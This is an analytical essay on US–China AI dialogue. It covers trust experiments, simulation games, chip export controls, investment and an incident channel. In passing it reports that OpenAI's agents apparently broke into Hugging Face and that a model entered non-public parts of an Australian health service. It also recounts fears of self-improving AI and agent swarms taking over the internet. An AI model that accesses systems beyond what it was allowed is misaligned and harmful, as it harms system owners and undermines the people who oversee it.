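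This supports the idea that talks can reveal intentions, since people apparently pick up useful information in conversation that a model of cheap talk leaves out. But in the experiment, the person a player is judging also makes the decision. He Lifeng might read Scott Bessent perfectly in a meeting and still learn little about what the Commerce Department, Congress or the next president will do. Experienced diplomats may also be harder to read than students. Meetings between Trump and Xi are closer to the experiment because the two presidents have far more control over what follows, although neither decides alone.

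### Reassurance without words

The AI talks may also lead to costly signals. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's argument that such signals build trust. They recruited 321 people, almost all undergraduates, at a Purdue University laboratory.

A computer paired the players at random and made each of them either benign or hostile. In the main round, the payments to a player were as follows:

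| | Benign player | Hostile player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | $1.00 | $0.67 |
| Only the partner cooperates | $0.67 | $1.00 |
| Neither cooperates | $0.33 | $0.33 |
| Only this player cooperates | $0 | $0 |

Two benign players therefore did best by cooperating, while a hostile player always gained by betraying its partner. Players knew their own type but were told only the chance that their partner was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. They could not talk. Before the main round, they played a first round with the same structure, where payments ranged from a fifth to twice those in the table. Each player then saw the partner's first-round choice and earned 50 cents for correctly guessing the partner's type.

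The results were in the direction Kydd predicted. When the first round was worth very little, hostile players often cooperated as bait, and benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves. When the first round was worth twice as much as the main one, benign players made nearly 85 per cent of them, but were much less willing to risk cooperating. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating when the first round had a moderate value.

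Players found it much harder to build trust than the theory implied. The model predicted that benign pairs, who had no real conflict, would always cooperate in the main round under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes. In practice, their best cooperation rate was just over 40 per cent across all levels of trust. It was 54 per cent when each player began with a two-thirds chance of being benign, so about half of the benign pairs still ended up in conflict under these good conditions.

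Low initial trust reduced cooperation, although Kydd's theory implied that it shouldn't. When players had a one-in-three chance of a benign partner, pairs in which both players were benign failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at moderate stakes.

Some of this caution lowered players' expected earnings. When trust was high and the first round was worth 0.6 times as much as the main one, benign players could expect to earn $0.91 by opening with cooperation and $0.65 by refusing. Yoder and Haynes found that, where opening with cooperation was the rational choice, benign players who refused guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated. Those who refused also revised their beliefs less after seeing their partner cooperate.

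Yoder and Haynes conclude that some people are disposed to assume the worst of others, while many are not. If officials differ in the same way, who leads a delegation could matter as much as what the other side offers. The experiment suggests that a single well-chosen gesture in the US–China talks, which start with little trust, would probably reduce suspicion but leave much of it in place.

### Role-played AI races

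Simulation games give up experimental control to include more of the real situation. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising held between September 2020 and July 2024. Players form four teams, which typically represent the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies.

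Each turn of the game covers about two years. The teams negotiate, then commit to actions without knowing what the others have chosen. They may take two policy actions, such as offering a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and they divide their research effort between faster progress and safety. They can keep some of these choices secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice. The race ends with radically transformative AI, which in the game means a technology that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

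Players had many chances to talk and often used them to gain an advantage. Technology companies spent much of their negotiating time persuading governments that safety was important, then neglected it in their own research. Teams publicly condemned others' dirty tricks while privately using similar ones. When the two governments raced each other, they often opened negotiations near the end, but under time pressure they usually failed to agree on terms.

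Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. In some of these, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or cheat. The more effort the teams had put into verification, the harder it was to cheat. Usually at least one team with a strong research programme cheated anyway. Some agreements collapsed amid cyberattacks or military conflict.

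In almost all the games, facilitators offered teams that were about to deploy the most advanced AI the option to wait. No team delayed deployment over an immediate safety concern, even though many players knew a good deal about AI risk. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked to stop the leader.

Games tended to end well when governments coordinated early, shared safety research or paused development before the last stage. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best chance of a good outcome comes from trust built over years and treaties with strong verification, and they warn against delaying talks until one side is about to win. Their view would favour starting a dialogue now, even if the first sessions achieve little.

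Losing teams in the games often attacked because they feared that the winner would impose its own political system on them, a subject that the official talks have barely touched. The facilitators came to believe that the two sides needed an agreement to leave each other's governments alone after one of them had won. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a believable promise of this kind would make being outpaced less harmful and restraint less risky. However, the winner might be strong enough to break the promise.

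Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew these observations from three facilitators who had helped design the game and who co-wrote the paper. The facilitators had filled in a record form for 17 of the 43 games and written client reports for about a quarter of them. For the study, they reread their forms, listed what they remembered, and sorted the points into themes in a session led by a fourth author, who had not run any of the games. Words such as "usually" and "common" therefore summarize the facilitators' experience and cannot be converted into reliable rates.

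There was also no comparison group of teams that could not talk, so the broken agreements can't show whether talking reduced the racing a little, had no effect or made deception easier. The design probably encouraged some of the behaviour, since it gave each team its own victory conditions and allowed secret actions. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators may have pushed stories in particular directions.

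Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States and 8 online, with most of the rest in continental Europe. Players were less comfortable playing China than playing Western governments. They usually made China the more predictable and safety-conscious power, and treated a Republican victory in an American election as a threat to existing agreements. These choices may reflect the players' views more than the character of either government. Games in which American and Chinese officials played their own side, or each other's, would be a much better test.

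### From players to governments

It isn't obvious which way using students instead of officials biases the results. Yoder and Haynes suggest that experienced policymakers might reason more carefully and so respond more to a costly signal than their subjects did. But many of those subjects were studying economics in a highly ranked programme and may have understood the incentives unusually well. An earlier comparison by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, which Yoder and Haynes discuss, found that military officers collected less information than undergraduates and were more reluctant to do nothing. Either tendency could be dangerous in a crisis between two nuclear powers.

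The small payments are a more serious problem. Increasing every payment by the same factor would not change a rational player's choice, but in national security the losses are also larger relative to the gains. If a benign player lost $2 when exploited in the main round of Yoder and Haynes's game, instead of getting nothing, it would need to be about 88 per cent sure of its partner before cooperating, up from 50 per cent. Political leaders also have to answer to voters or their party for trusting the wrong partner, while students in an experiment do not. The cooperation rates in these experiments are therefore probably higher than they would be in the AI race.

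Longer timescales could make communication between governments either more or less effective than it is in experiments. Laboratory partners are typically strangers who meet for a few minutes, while American and Chinese officials can get to know each other over years and punish a broken promise later, but they also bring old grievances. Balliet found no significant difference between communication before a repeated game and communication during it. This might suggest that one good conversation is enough, but repeated games in a laboratory don't include changes of president or a technology that could make an old bargain worthless. Intelligence Rising includes both, and agreements in it often failed, but it compresses many years into a session of four or five hours.

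Communication can help people identify partners who want to cooperate, and this is the finding most likely to apply to US–China dialogue. The size of the benefit probably won't be the same, because governments have more to lose than study participants and their negotiators don't fully control what happens after the talks. None of these studies measured government spending or export controls, so they are better evidence about beliefs than about the pace of the race.

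Researchers could test the effect of the actual talks more directly. Pollsters in both countries could tell a random half of their respondents what Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026, then ask everyone how threatening the other country's AI seems and how much their own country should spend on AI. If an expert dialogue has more suitable applicants than places, its organisers could choose participants by lot and question both those chosen and those turned away a year later. Officials would be much harder to study this way, because governments are unlikely to choose their negotiators at random.

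## The official talks and what each government did next

In experiments, people who can talk tend to cooperate more. The nearest equivalent for governments is to compare what they agreed with what they did next. The United States and China have held seven rounds of talks since 2023 in which AI was a subject, counting the New York session that prepared for the Washington summit. The table lists each competitive measure that came within about two months after a round, beside the most recent round before it. It includes tariffs and limits on minerals as well as chip controls, because both governments have used trade measures in disputes over technology.

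| Round | Led by | Main result on AI | What Washington did next | What Beijing did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Biden, Xi | Agreement to hold government talks | No major new chip rule (the last came in October) | Banned exports of rare-earth processing technology |
| Geneva, 14 May 2024 | Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center; Yang Tao | Exchange of views, no joint text | Raised tariffs the same day; drafted limits on investment in Chinese AI | Threatened to respond to the tariffs |
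| Lima, 16 November 2024 | Biden, Xi | Human control of nuclear decisions | Restricted memory chips and chip-making tools; issued the AI Diffusion Rule | Banned exports of three minerals to the United States |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump, Xi | AI discussed, no separate agreement known | Imposed trade curbs | Protested about the curbs |
| New York, 20 September 2026 | Bessent, He Lifeng | First AI session within the trade talks | See Washington | See Washington |
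| Washington, 24 September 2026 | Trump, Xi | Dialogue and incident channel | Restricted rented computing power | Threatened countermeasures |
| Shenzhen, 19 November 2026 | Trump, Xi | Call for coordination on AI safety | Blacklisted South-East Asian companies; threatened tariffs | Extended its pause on mineral controls |

Both governments issued trade and technology measures so often in these years that almost any two-month period would contain one, so the table doesn't show that the talks failed. How each measure came about is more informative than its date.

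### Geneva and Lima

Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Center of the State Department led the American delegation at the Geneva talks in May 2024. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation. The two sides published separate accounts, and both called the discussion constructive. The National Security Council also called it candid and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The foreign ministry said the Chinese delegation had objected to American restrictions on China's AI sector.

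On the day of the Geneva talks, President Biden raised tariffs on about $18 billion of Chinese goods, and the tariff on semiconductors was to double to 50 per cent by 2025. The talks can't have caused this, because American trade officials had begun the underlying review in 2022. At most, the timing shows that the White House did not think the talks were worth a short delay to the tariffs. That June, the Treasury published draft limits on American investment in Chinese AI. These also originated before the talks, in an order that Biden had signed the year before.

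In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sixteen days later, the Commerce Department restricted sales of high-bandwidth memory, a component of advanced AI chips, along with 24 types of chip-making equipment, and added 140 companies and other bodies to its export blacklist. China answered within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. A Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, describes the ban as retaliation for the widening chip curbs.

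The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before leaving office. It would have limited sales of advanced chips to most countries, but the next administration never enforced it. Neither side was likely to show restraint at that point, because the outgoing government had little time to finish its rules and Beijing had little reason to reward promises from a president who was about to leave.

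### A year without AI talks

The two governments held no official round of talks on AI in 2025, but the year included both a sharp escalation and the largest easing since the talks began. In April, Washington began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, and in July it agreed to allow sales again. In the autumn, the Commerce Department extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, and China announced sweeping controls on rare earths.

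Trump and Xi ended this exchange with a trade truce in South Korea at the end of October. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, and to stop retaliating against American chipmakers. The White House overstated the first commitment, since China only suspended its controls for a fixed period. In September 2026, the White House was still working on "supply chain shortages related to rare earths", according to a fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

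Washington suspended the extension of the blacklist for a year. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers.

These were the most important relaxations of chip controls in the period, and no AI dialogue was under way when they happened. Bloomberg attributes part of Washington's retreat in the trade war to China's mineral controls. Trade negotiators can produce calm without an AI dialogue, as they did that year, so later calm would not by itself be evidence that such a dialogue had worked.

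### AI joins the trade talks

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 was the first by an American president since 2017. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) opens with an agreement to build a relationship of "strategic stability", a phrase both governments have since repeated. The presidents also chartered a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, through which officials discuss tariffs and market access.

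Chinese and American analysts interpreted the visit differently. Fudan University (2026) published an assessment that the visit had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue". In *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026), analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, judged that Beijing wanted to prolong the truce and head off new tariffs and export controls. The two views are compatible, because a government can want safer AI and also value talks that make it awkward for the other side to impose new controls. By July, He Lifeng was raising concerns with Bessent about recent American trade curbs.

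Bessent and He held the next AI discussion in New York in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry called it the first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That qualification explains why some reports count New York as the first AI dialogue, even though officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, but in 2026 the two governments assigned AI to their trade negotiators.

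The ministry said the subjects of that round also included mutual tariff cuts, the two new boards and an extension of the Kuala Lumpur arrangement, which contains the terms of the truce. Putting AI on this agenda is practical because Bessent and He meet often and can reach their presidents quickly. But it also lets either government use the AI sessions as leverage in a tariff dispute, and makes the effect of the AI talks very hard to separate from that of the trade talks.

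### Two accounts of the Washington summit

After the summit of 24 September, each government published its own list of outcomes. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

The two governments describe nearly the same agreement on AI. Under the American text, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the countries "established" a dialogue on the risks and benefits of super intelligence and agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese version, reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), also includes a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents, but refers to AI instead of super intelligence.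 The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while Xinhua said it would take place in November.

The larger difference is over the dialogue's purpose. Bessent later told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list that subject. Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI rather than guard against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. His remark was probably aimed at export controls, though he also spoke of preventing misuse.

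Neither government promised to slow down, spend less or hold back a model. Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫发布“公平与对等”对华关系事实清单* (2026) summarises the White House fact sheet item by item. The fact sheet covers drug precursors, coal, tariffs and two pandas for Atlanta's zoo, but not chip controls. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, thought these limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

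### The chip rule and the Shenzhen summit

The next major American measure was the Commerce Department's rule of 16 November. It closed a gap in the earlier controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips but let them rent the same chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that chips rented overseas would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 per cent.

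According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips now need an American licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The rule applies worldwide. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's operations per second with the size of the numbers it handles. That is about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of its more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*.

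Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. Data centres that share work count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's computing between two sites. Access through an intermediary also counts towards the limit. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence once it starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale. Sellers must also obtain evidence that a data centre checks who owns its customers. Advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence, because the department sees a higher risk that buyers there will pass them on.

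The rule gives operators that already serve Chinese customers 90 days to obtain a licence, and it exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products or posts, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*. The department also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, though this changed little in practice.

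China's commerce ministry responded the next day, accusing Washington of abusing export controls and departing from the consensus between the two presidents. It warned that it would take countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Bloomberg interprets the mention of a consensus as code for the trade truce.

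The new rule was due to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, but the meeting was still friendly. Xi greeted Trump at the airport, the first time he had done so for any foreign leader, according to The Straits Times. Trump told him that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem between them. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi called for closer communication and coordination on AI to guard against safety risks and keep the technology under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions.

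Both cooperation and rivalry continued the following week. On 23 and 24 November, US and Chinese officials discussed farm trade in Beijing. On the 24th, Caixin reported that the United States had blacklisted Megaspeed, a company linked to the Nvidia scandal, and other South-East Asian firms, including one connected to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Also that day, China extended its pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony controls beyond 27 November, when the pause had been due to expire. Soon afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. By then Trump was threatening tariffs of up to 20 per cent on China, the European Union, India and eleven other economies, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

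### The session planned for 27 November

It is unclear whether the next AI session took place. 聯合新聞網 reported that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade talks, partly online. No official statement or press report of the session itself is known. It may still have taken place, because officials sometimes meet without announcing it, and China's commerce ministry took several days to describe the New York session in September.

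The evidence for the date is thin. The governments had not announced one by 17 November. The same Taiwanese report describes the September commitment as a session in the fourth quarter, which is looser than the wording from either Washington or Beijing. A December session would satisfy the report's version of the commitment but not the official ones.

Expectations for the session, if it took place, were low. Experts told VOA that it would count as a success if the two sides exchanged information about recent incidents, safety practices and their assessments of the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University used the phrase "low-hanging fruit" for a conversation about how each country sees those risks. The public record of the renewed talks contains no such exchange.

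### What the incident channel lacks

The channel is the most concrete product of the talks, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the announcement left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would tell the other. Tracing an alert from the company where something goes wrong to the other government helps show what is missing.

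First, the company has to discover the problem and tell its own government. The domestic reporting rules Paul Triolo described to VOA would require companies to do the latter. Without such rules, a government could learn about a failure from the press and have nothing to pass on. Discovery can also be slow. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in dates the attack to 11–13 July 2026. The company found only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, so an alert sent then would have arrived a week after the attack ended.

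Officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo expects a likely trigger to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers or websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patient records. If the service had been Chinese, the incident would warrant an alert under Triolo's test, but probably not under Chan's.

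A low threshold for using the channel would give both sides regular practice and would catch an intrusion before the victim mistook it for an attack. It would also require each government to reveal more of its companies' failures to a rival. With a high threshold, officials might use the channel for the first time during an emergency.

The channel also needs people who can write and understand the alerts. Triolo thinks it will need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in the two countries' existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Neither government has publicly named anyone. In the meantime, a warning about a runaway program might have to go through a finance minister's office, even though the message depends on technical detail. Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they exchange.

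Finally, the receiving government has to know what an alert obliges it to do. Christopher LaRoche, who raised the case of stray AI agents in sensitive infrastructure, argues that the two countries have no common understanding of how to respond, according to EconoTimes. An agreement might cover whether the recipient should wait before retaliating, how soon the sender must follow up, and whether either side may publish the warning.

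Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel is much better suited to accidents, because a government that had ordered an attack would be unlikely to report it and might use the channel to pass it off as an accident. She says an alert about an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. That would require an agreed way to bypass the technical staff who would otherwise check it first.

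### Did the talks restrain anyone?

One explanation for this record is that the AI talks changed nothing. The American measures seem to have arisen independently of them. The tariffs of May 2024 came from a review begun in 2022. The House of Representatives passed a bill against remote access to chips in January 2026, ten months before the Commerce Department issued its rule, which lawyers writing in The National Law Review called "long-awaited". Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, attributes the rule to the controversy over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule also came shortly after Trump's party lost the midterm elections, when critics of China in Washington had more influence.

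But a list of published measures leaves out any that officials considered and dropped, and evidence for a second explanation, that talks delayed or softened controls, would have to come from those. The clearest report of such a delay comes from July 2025, when the *Financial Times* wrote that officials had told the Commerce Department to avoid tough moves against China, to protect the trade negotiations and help Trump secure a meeting with Xi. So talks can hold back export controls, but these were trade talks, and the two governments had no AI dialogue at the time.

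The administration published a major control three days before the Shenzhen summit. Officials might have written a harsher rule if no summit had been planned, but the rule's concessions, licensed H200 sales and 90 days for data centres, also have commercial explanations. Trump had approved H200 sales during the gap in AI talks. He also supports Huang and had lobbied Nvidia to take him back as chief executive, which it did within days of the summit. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official now at Georgetown University, said that China would see Huang's return as "a huge victory" because it shows that Trump believes in selling technology to China.

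The third explanation is that the trade truce accounts for both the talks and the restraint. The strongest evidence for it comes from China's responses to two American chip rules. In December 2024, China responded to new controls within a day by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In November 2026, eight days after another set of controls, it extended a pause on that ban, although it could have retaliated by letting the pause expire. The two governments had recently discussed AI on both occasions, but they had a truce to protect only in 2026.

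Two cases are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in other ways. In 2024, Beijing was dealing with an American president who had weeks left in office. In 2026, it expected to see Trump again in Miami in December. Xi also has domestic reasons to want stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, where he is expected to win a fourth term. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient while Washington decides what it wants, and that it still has "many options". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University thinks Beijing is protecting the truce while stopping the dispute over AI from spreading.

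The truce explains Chinese restraint well. Domestic politics explains the American rule better than the truce does, because the rule put the truce at risk. The separate effect of the AI dialogue is harder to identify. It may have given officials who favour the truce another reason to keep it, or made a summit easier to present as a success, but no one involved has publicly attributed a changed decision on chips or minerals to something they learned in the AI talks.

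Events over the next few months could distinguish between these explanations. The truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the 90 days for existing data centres end in mid-February. If the truce lapses and the two governments still hold AI sessions, use the incident channel and avoid new restrictions, there will be much stronger evidence that the AI dialogue has an effect of its own. If AI sessions stop when the tariff dispute worsens, that would suggest they depended on the truce.

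## Investment and the pace of AI development since the talks began

Companies pay for most of the AI race, so if the talks had eased it, their budgets are one place where the change should appear. The table lists yearly capital spending, which covers data centres, chips and other long-lasting equipment, alongside the talks. The American column shows the combined spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. All figures are rounded.

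| Year | Talks that covered AI | Four US companies ($ billion) | Alibaba (billion yuan) | Tencent (billion yuan) | ByteDance (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Woodside | 150 | 33 | 24 | No reliable figure |
| 2024 | Geneva, Lima | 230 | 86 | 77 | 80 |
| 2025 | None | 400 | 380 pledged over three years | 80 | 150 |
| 2026 | Beijing, New York, Washington, Shenzhen | Amazon alone planned about 200 | Second year of the pledge | No full-year figure | 160 planned |

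The American and Tencent figures come from company accounts. The American totals vary by tens of billions of dollars depending on how one counts leased equipment. Alibaba's financial year starts in April. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is private, so its figures are estimates from brokers and the press.

American spending grew fastest in 2025, the year without AI talks, but Tencent's spending hardly grew that year after tripling in 2024. Tencent's managers said they could not get enough AI chips. The American growth might suggest that talks hold spending back, but Tencent's figures do not fit that pattern.

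China also timed its state investment independently of the talks. It set up the third phase of its national chip fund on 24 May 2024, ten days after the Geneva talks, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the 2014 and 2019 phases combined. Beijing could hardly have recruited the big state banks as investors in ten days, so the talks did not cause the fund. The prospect of talks did not persuade Beijing to wait, either. In January 2025 it added a 60 billion yuan fund for AI companies.

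### Why the totals can't isolate the talks

Customer demand, chip supply and competition at home all affect these budgets, and diplomatic talks would not change any of these factors quickly. Lin Junyang, who led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that meeting daily demand already took up most of the computing power available to Chinese developers, according to Inc. Russia. At the same conference, Tencent's Yao Shunyu said that China had plenty of electricity but too little capacity to make chips, especially the lithography machines that print their circuits. He added that American businesses were more willing to pay for AI, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

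Counting the talks, there are four possible causes and only four yearly figures, too few to separate the causes. Quarterly accounts would provide more figures, but companies order equipment long before they pay for it, and nobody knows how long a change in their plans would take to appear in the accounts. The effect could also be too small to notice. If a round of talks had cut the growth of American spending by five percentage points, it would have reduced the four companies' 2025 spending by less than $12 billion, which is a smaller difference than the one made by how leases are treated.

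A surge in spending may also prompt talks by worrying presidents enough to discuss AI. Talks and spending would then rise together, even if each session slightly reduced what companies later spent.

### A test that could work

Share prices react to news within minutes, which makes them more useful than annual budgets for measuring the effects of the talks. In an event study, economists estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then check whether the shares departed from that pattern when unexpected news arrived. A surprise cancellation of an AI session, or a leak about its agenda, would suit this method better than a summit announced weeks earlier, because investors have already adjusted to the summit.

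If investors thought the talks would restore China's access to American chips, good news about the talks should raise Nvidia's share price and lower those of Chinese chip designers, which would face stronger competition. If investors expected the talks to slow the race, the same news should lower the share prices of companies in both countries that build and equip data centres. Comparing Chinese chip designers with Chinese exporters would help to remove the effect of tariff news, which has accompanied every AI session since AI became part of the trade talks.

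The fewer the events, the larger their average effect on share prices must be for such a study to detect it. Suppose a chip designer's shares typically move 3 per cent a day for reasons unrelated to the events. A single piece of news would have to move them about 6 per cent to stand out. With seven equally surprising events, an average move of about 2.3 per cent would be enough.

Researchers could also count the data-centre projects that companies announced, enlarged or cancelled in the weeks around the same news. This would track investment more closely than share prices do, but companies often time announcements for publicity, so the count would need to cover a longer period and more events.

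No study of either kind is known for the US–China AI talks, and the few reported market moves are easy to misread. On 15 September 2026, after American executives had called for slower AI development and China had published new safety guidance, shares in the Chinese cybersecurity company Sinovatio rose by as much as 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. It was their fourth day of gains, so the rally had begun before either event. On 30 November, shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell on the day Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a second essay urging caution. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) attributed the fall to a passage about Anthropic replacing outside software with its own.

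### What weak H200 orders suggest

Chinese chip purchases may be better evidence of what Beijing expects from the talks than its statements are. Replacing Nvidia's stronger chips is expensive, and Beijing would have less reason to do it if it expected diplomacy to secure a steady supply of them.

Bessent described "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. He has an interest in saying so, because weak demand makes the sales look less risky to critics in Washington. But reports from January 2026 suggested that Beijing might be holding back orders to favour domestic chips. That was four months before the presidents resumed discussing AI, so disappointment with the new dialogue can't have been the reason.

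Even a successful dialogue might not give Beijing what it wants. The Straits Times reported that at Shenzhen, Trump seemed keen to restrict the most sophisticated chips while letting American companies keep selling less advanced ones. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University said after the summit that it would not change America's decision to compete with China. If officials in Beijing agree, it makes sense for them to build a domestic chip supply however friendly the meetings are.

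Orders may be weak for other reasons. Beijing has supported its chip industry since long before the AI talks and might do so even if it fully trusted Washington. Until November, Chinese companies could also rent processors better than the H200 in foreign data centres, which made the H200 less attractive to buy. The new American limits on renting make it possible to distinguish these explanations. If companies avoided the H200 because of price and convenience, orders should rise as rented computing becomes scarce. If orders stay low while Chinese AI companies are short of computing power, official policy is the more likely reason.

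Investment in domestic alternatives has continued through the renewed talks. On 30 November the AI company SenseTime and Hong Kong's science park corporation opened a computing hub designed around domestic AI chips, according to The Standard's *SenseTime and HKSTP launch Hong Kong’s first domestic intelligent computing hub*. The partners must have planned the hub well before the Shenzhen summit, so its opening is weak evidence of how they reacted to that meeting. On balance, the evidence suggests that Beijing is not relying on talks to restore its access, and weak orders are only a small part of it.

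### The companies' calls to slow down

Investment in AI can continue even when development slows, since a company can keep building data centres while it delays training a new model. In 2026 the leading American laboratories slowed some of their work, for reasons that had little to do with diplomacy.

That September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI development. The first was that AI systems were starting to help build their successors, and this recursive self-improvement might outrun people's ability to control it. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which had convinced him that a more capable swarm could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among democracies,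 and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments as far as compliance could be checked. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him.

On 30 November Amodei and OpenAI each went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January 2027. It wanted time to protect the model better against theft and make its behaviour more reliable. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

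Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. The regulator could extend the wait. He also wanted the government to have the power to halt the training or use of dangerous models. Anthropic is testing a 14-day version of the wait and may still use the new model for safety research during that time.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI plans to publish its own results even though they are commercially sensitive. A shared measure would make an agreement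 easier to define. But it would show rivals how close they are, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that knowledge can make them take more risk.

OpenAI said that its September pause had "a real competitive cost". The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was measuring the delay against American rivals. He praised the US–China incident channel in a footnote, but neither company cited the talks as a reason for slowing down.

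### Would slowing down cost America its lead?

Trump rejected the September calls for an AI slowdown within two days, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He also called the warnings exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces" (MPR News, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). He later agreed with the AI companies on voluntary safety standards, including independent audits. Congress may still send him legislation, which the Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made more likely.

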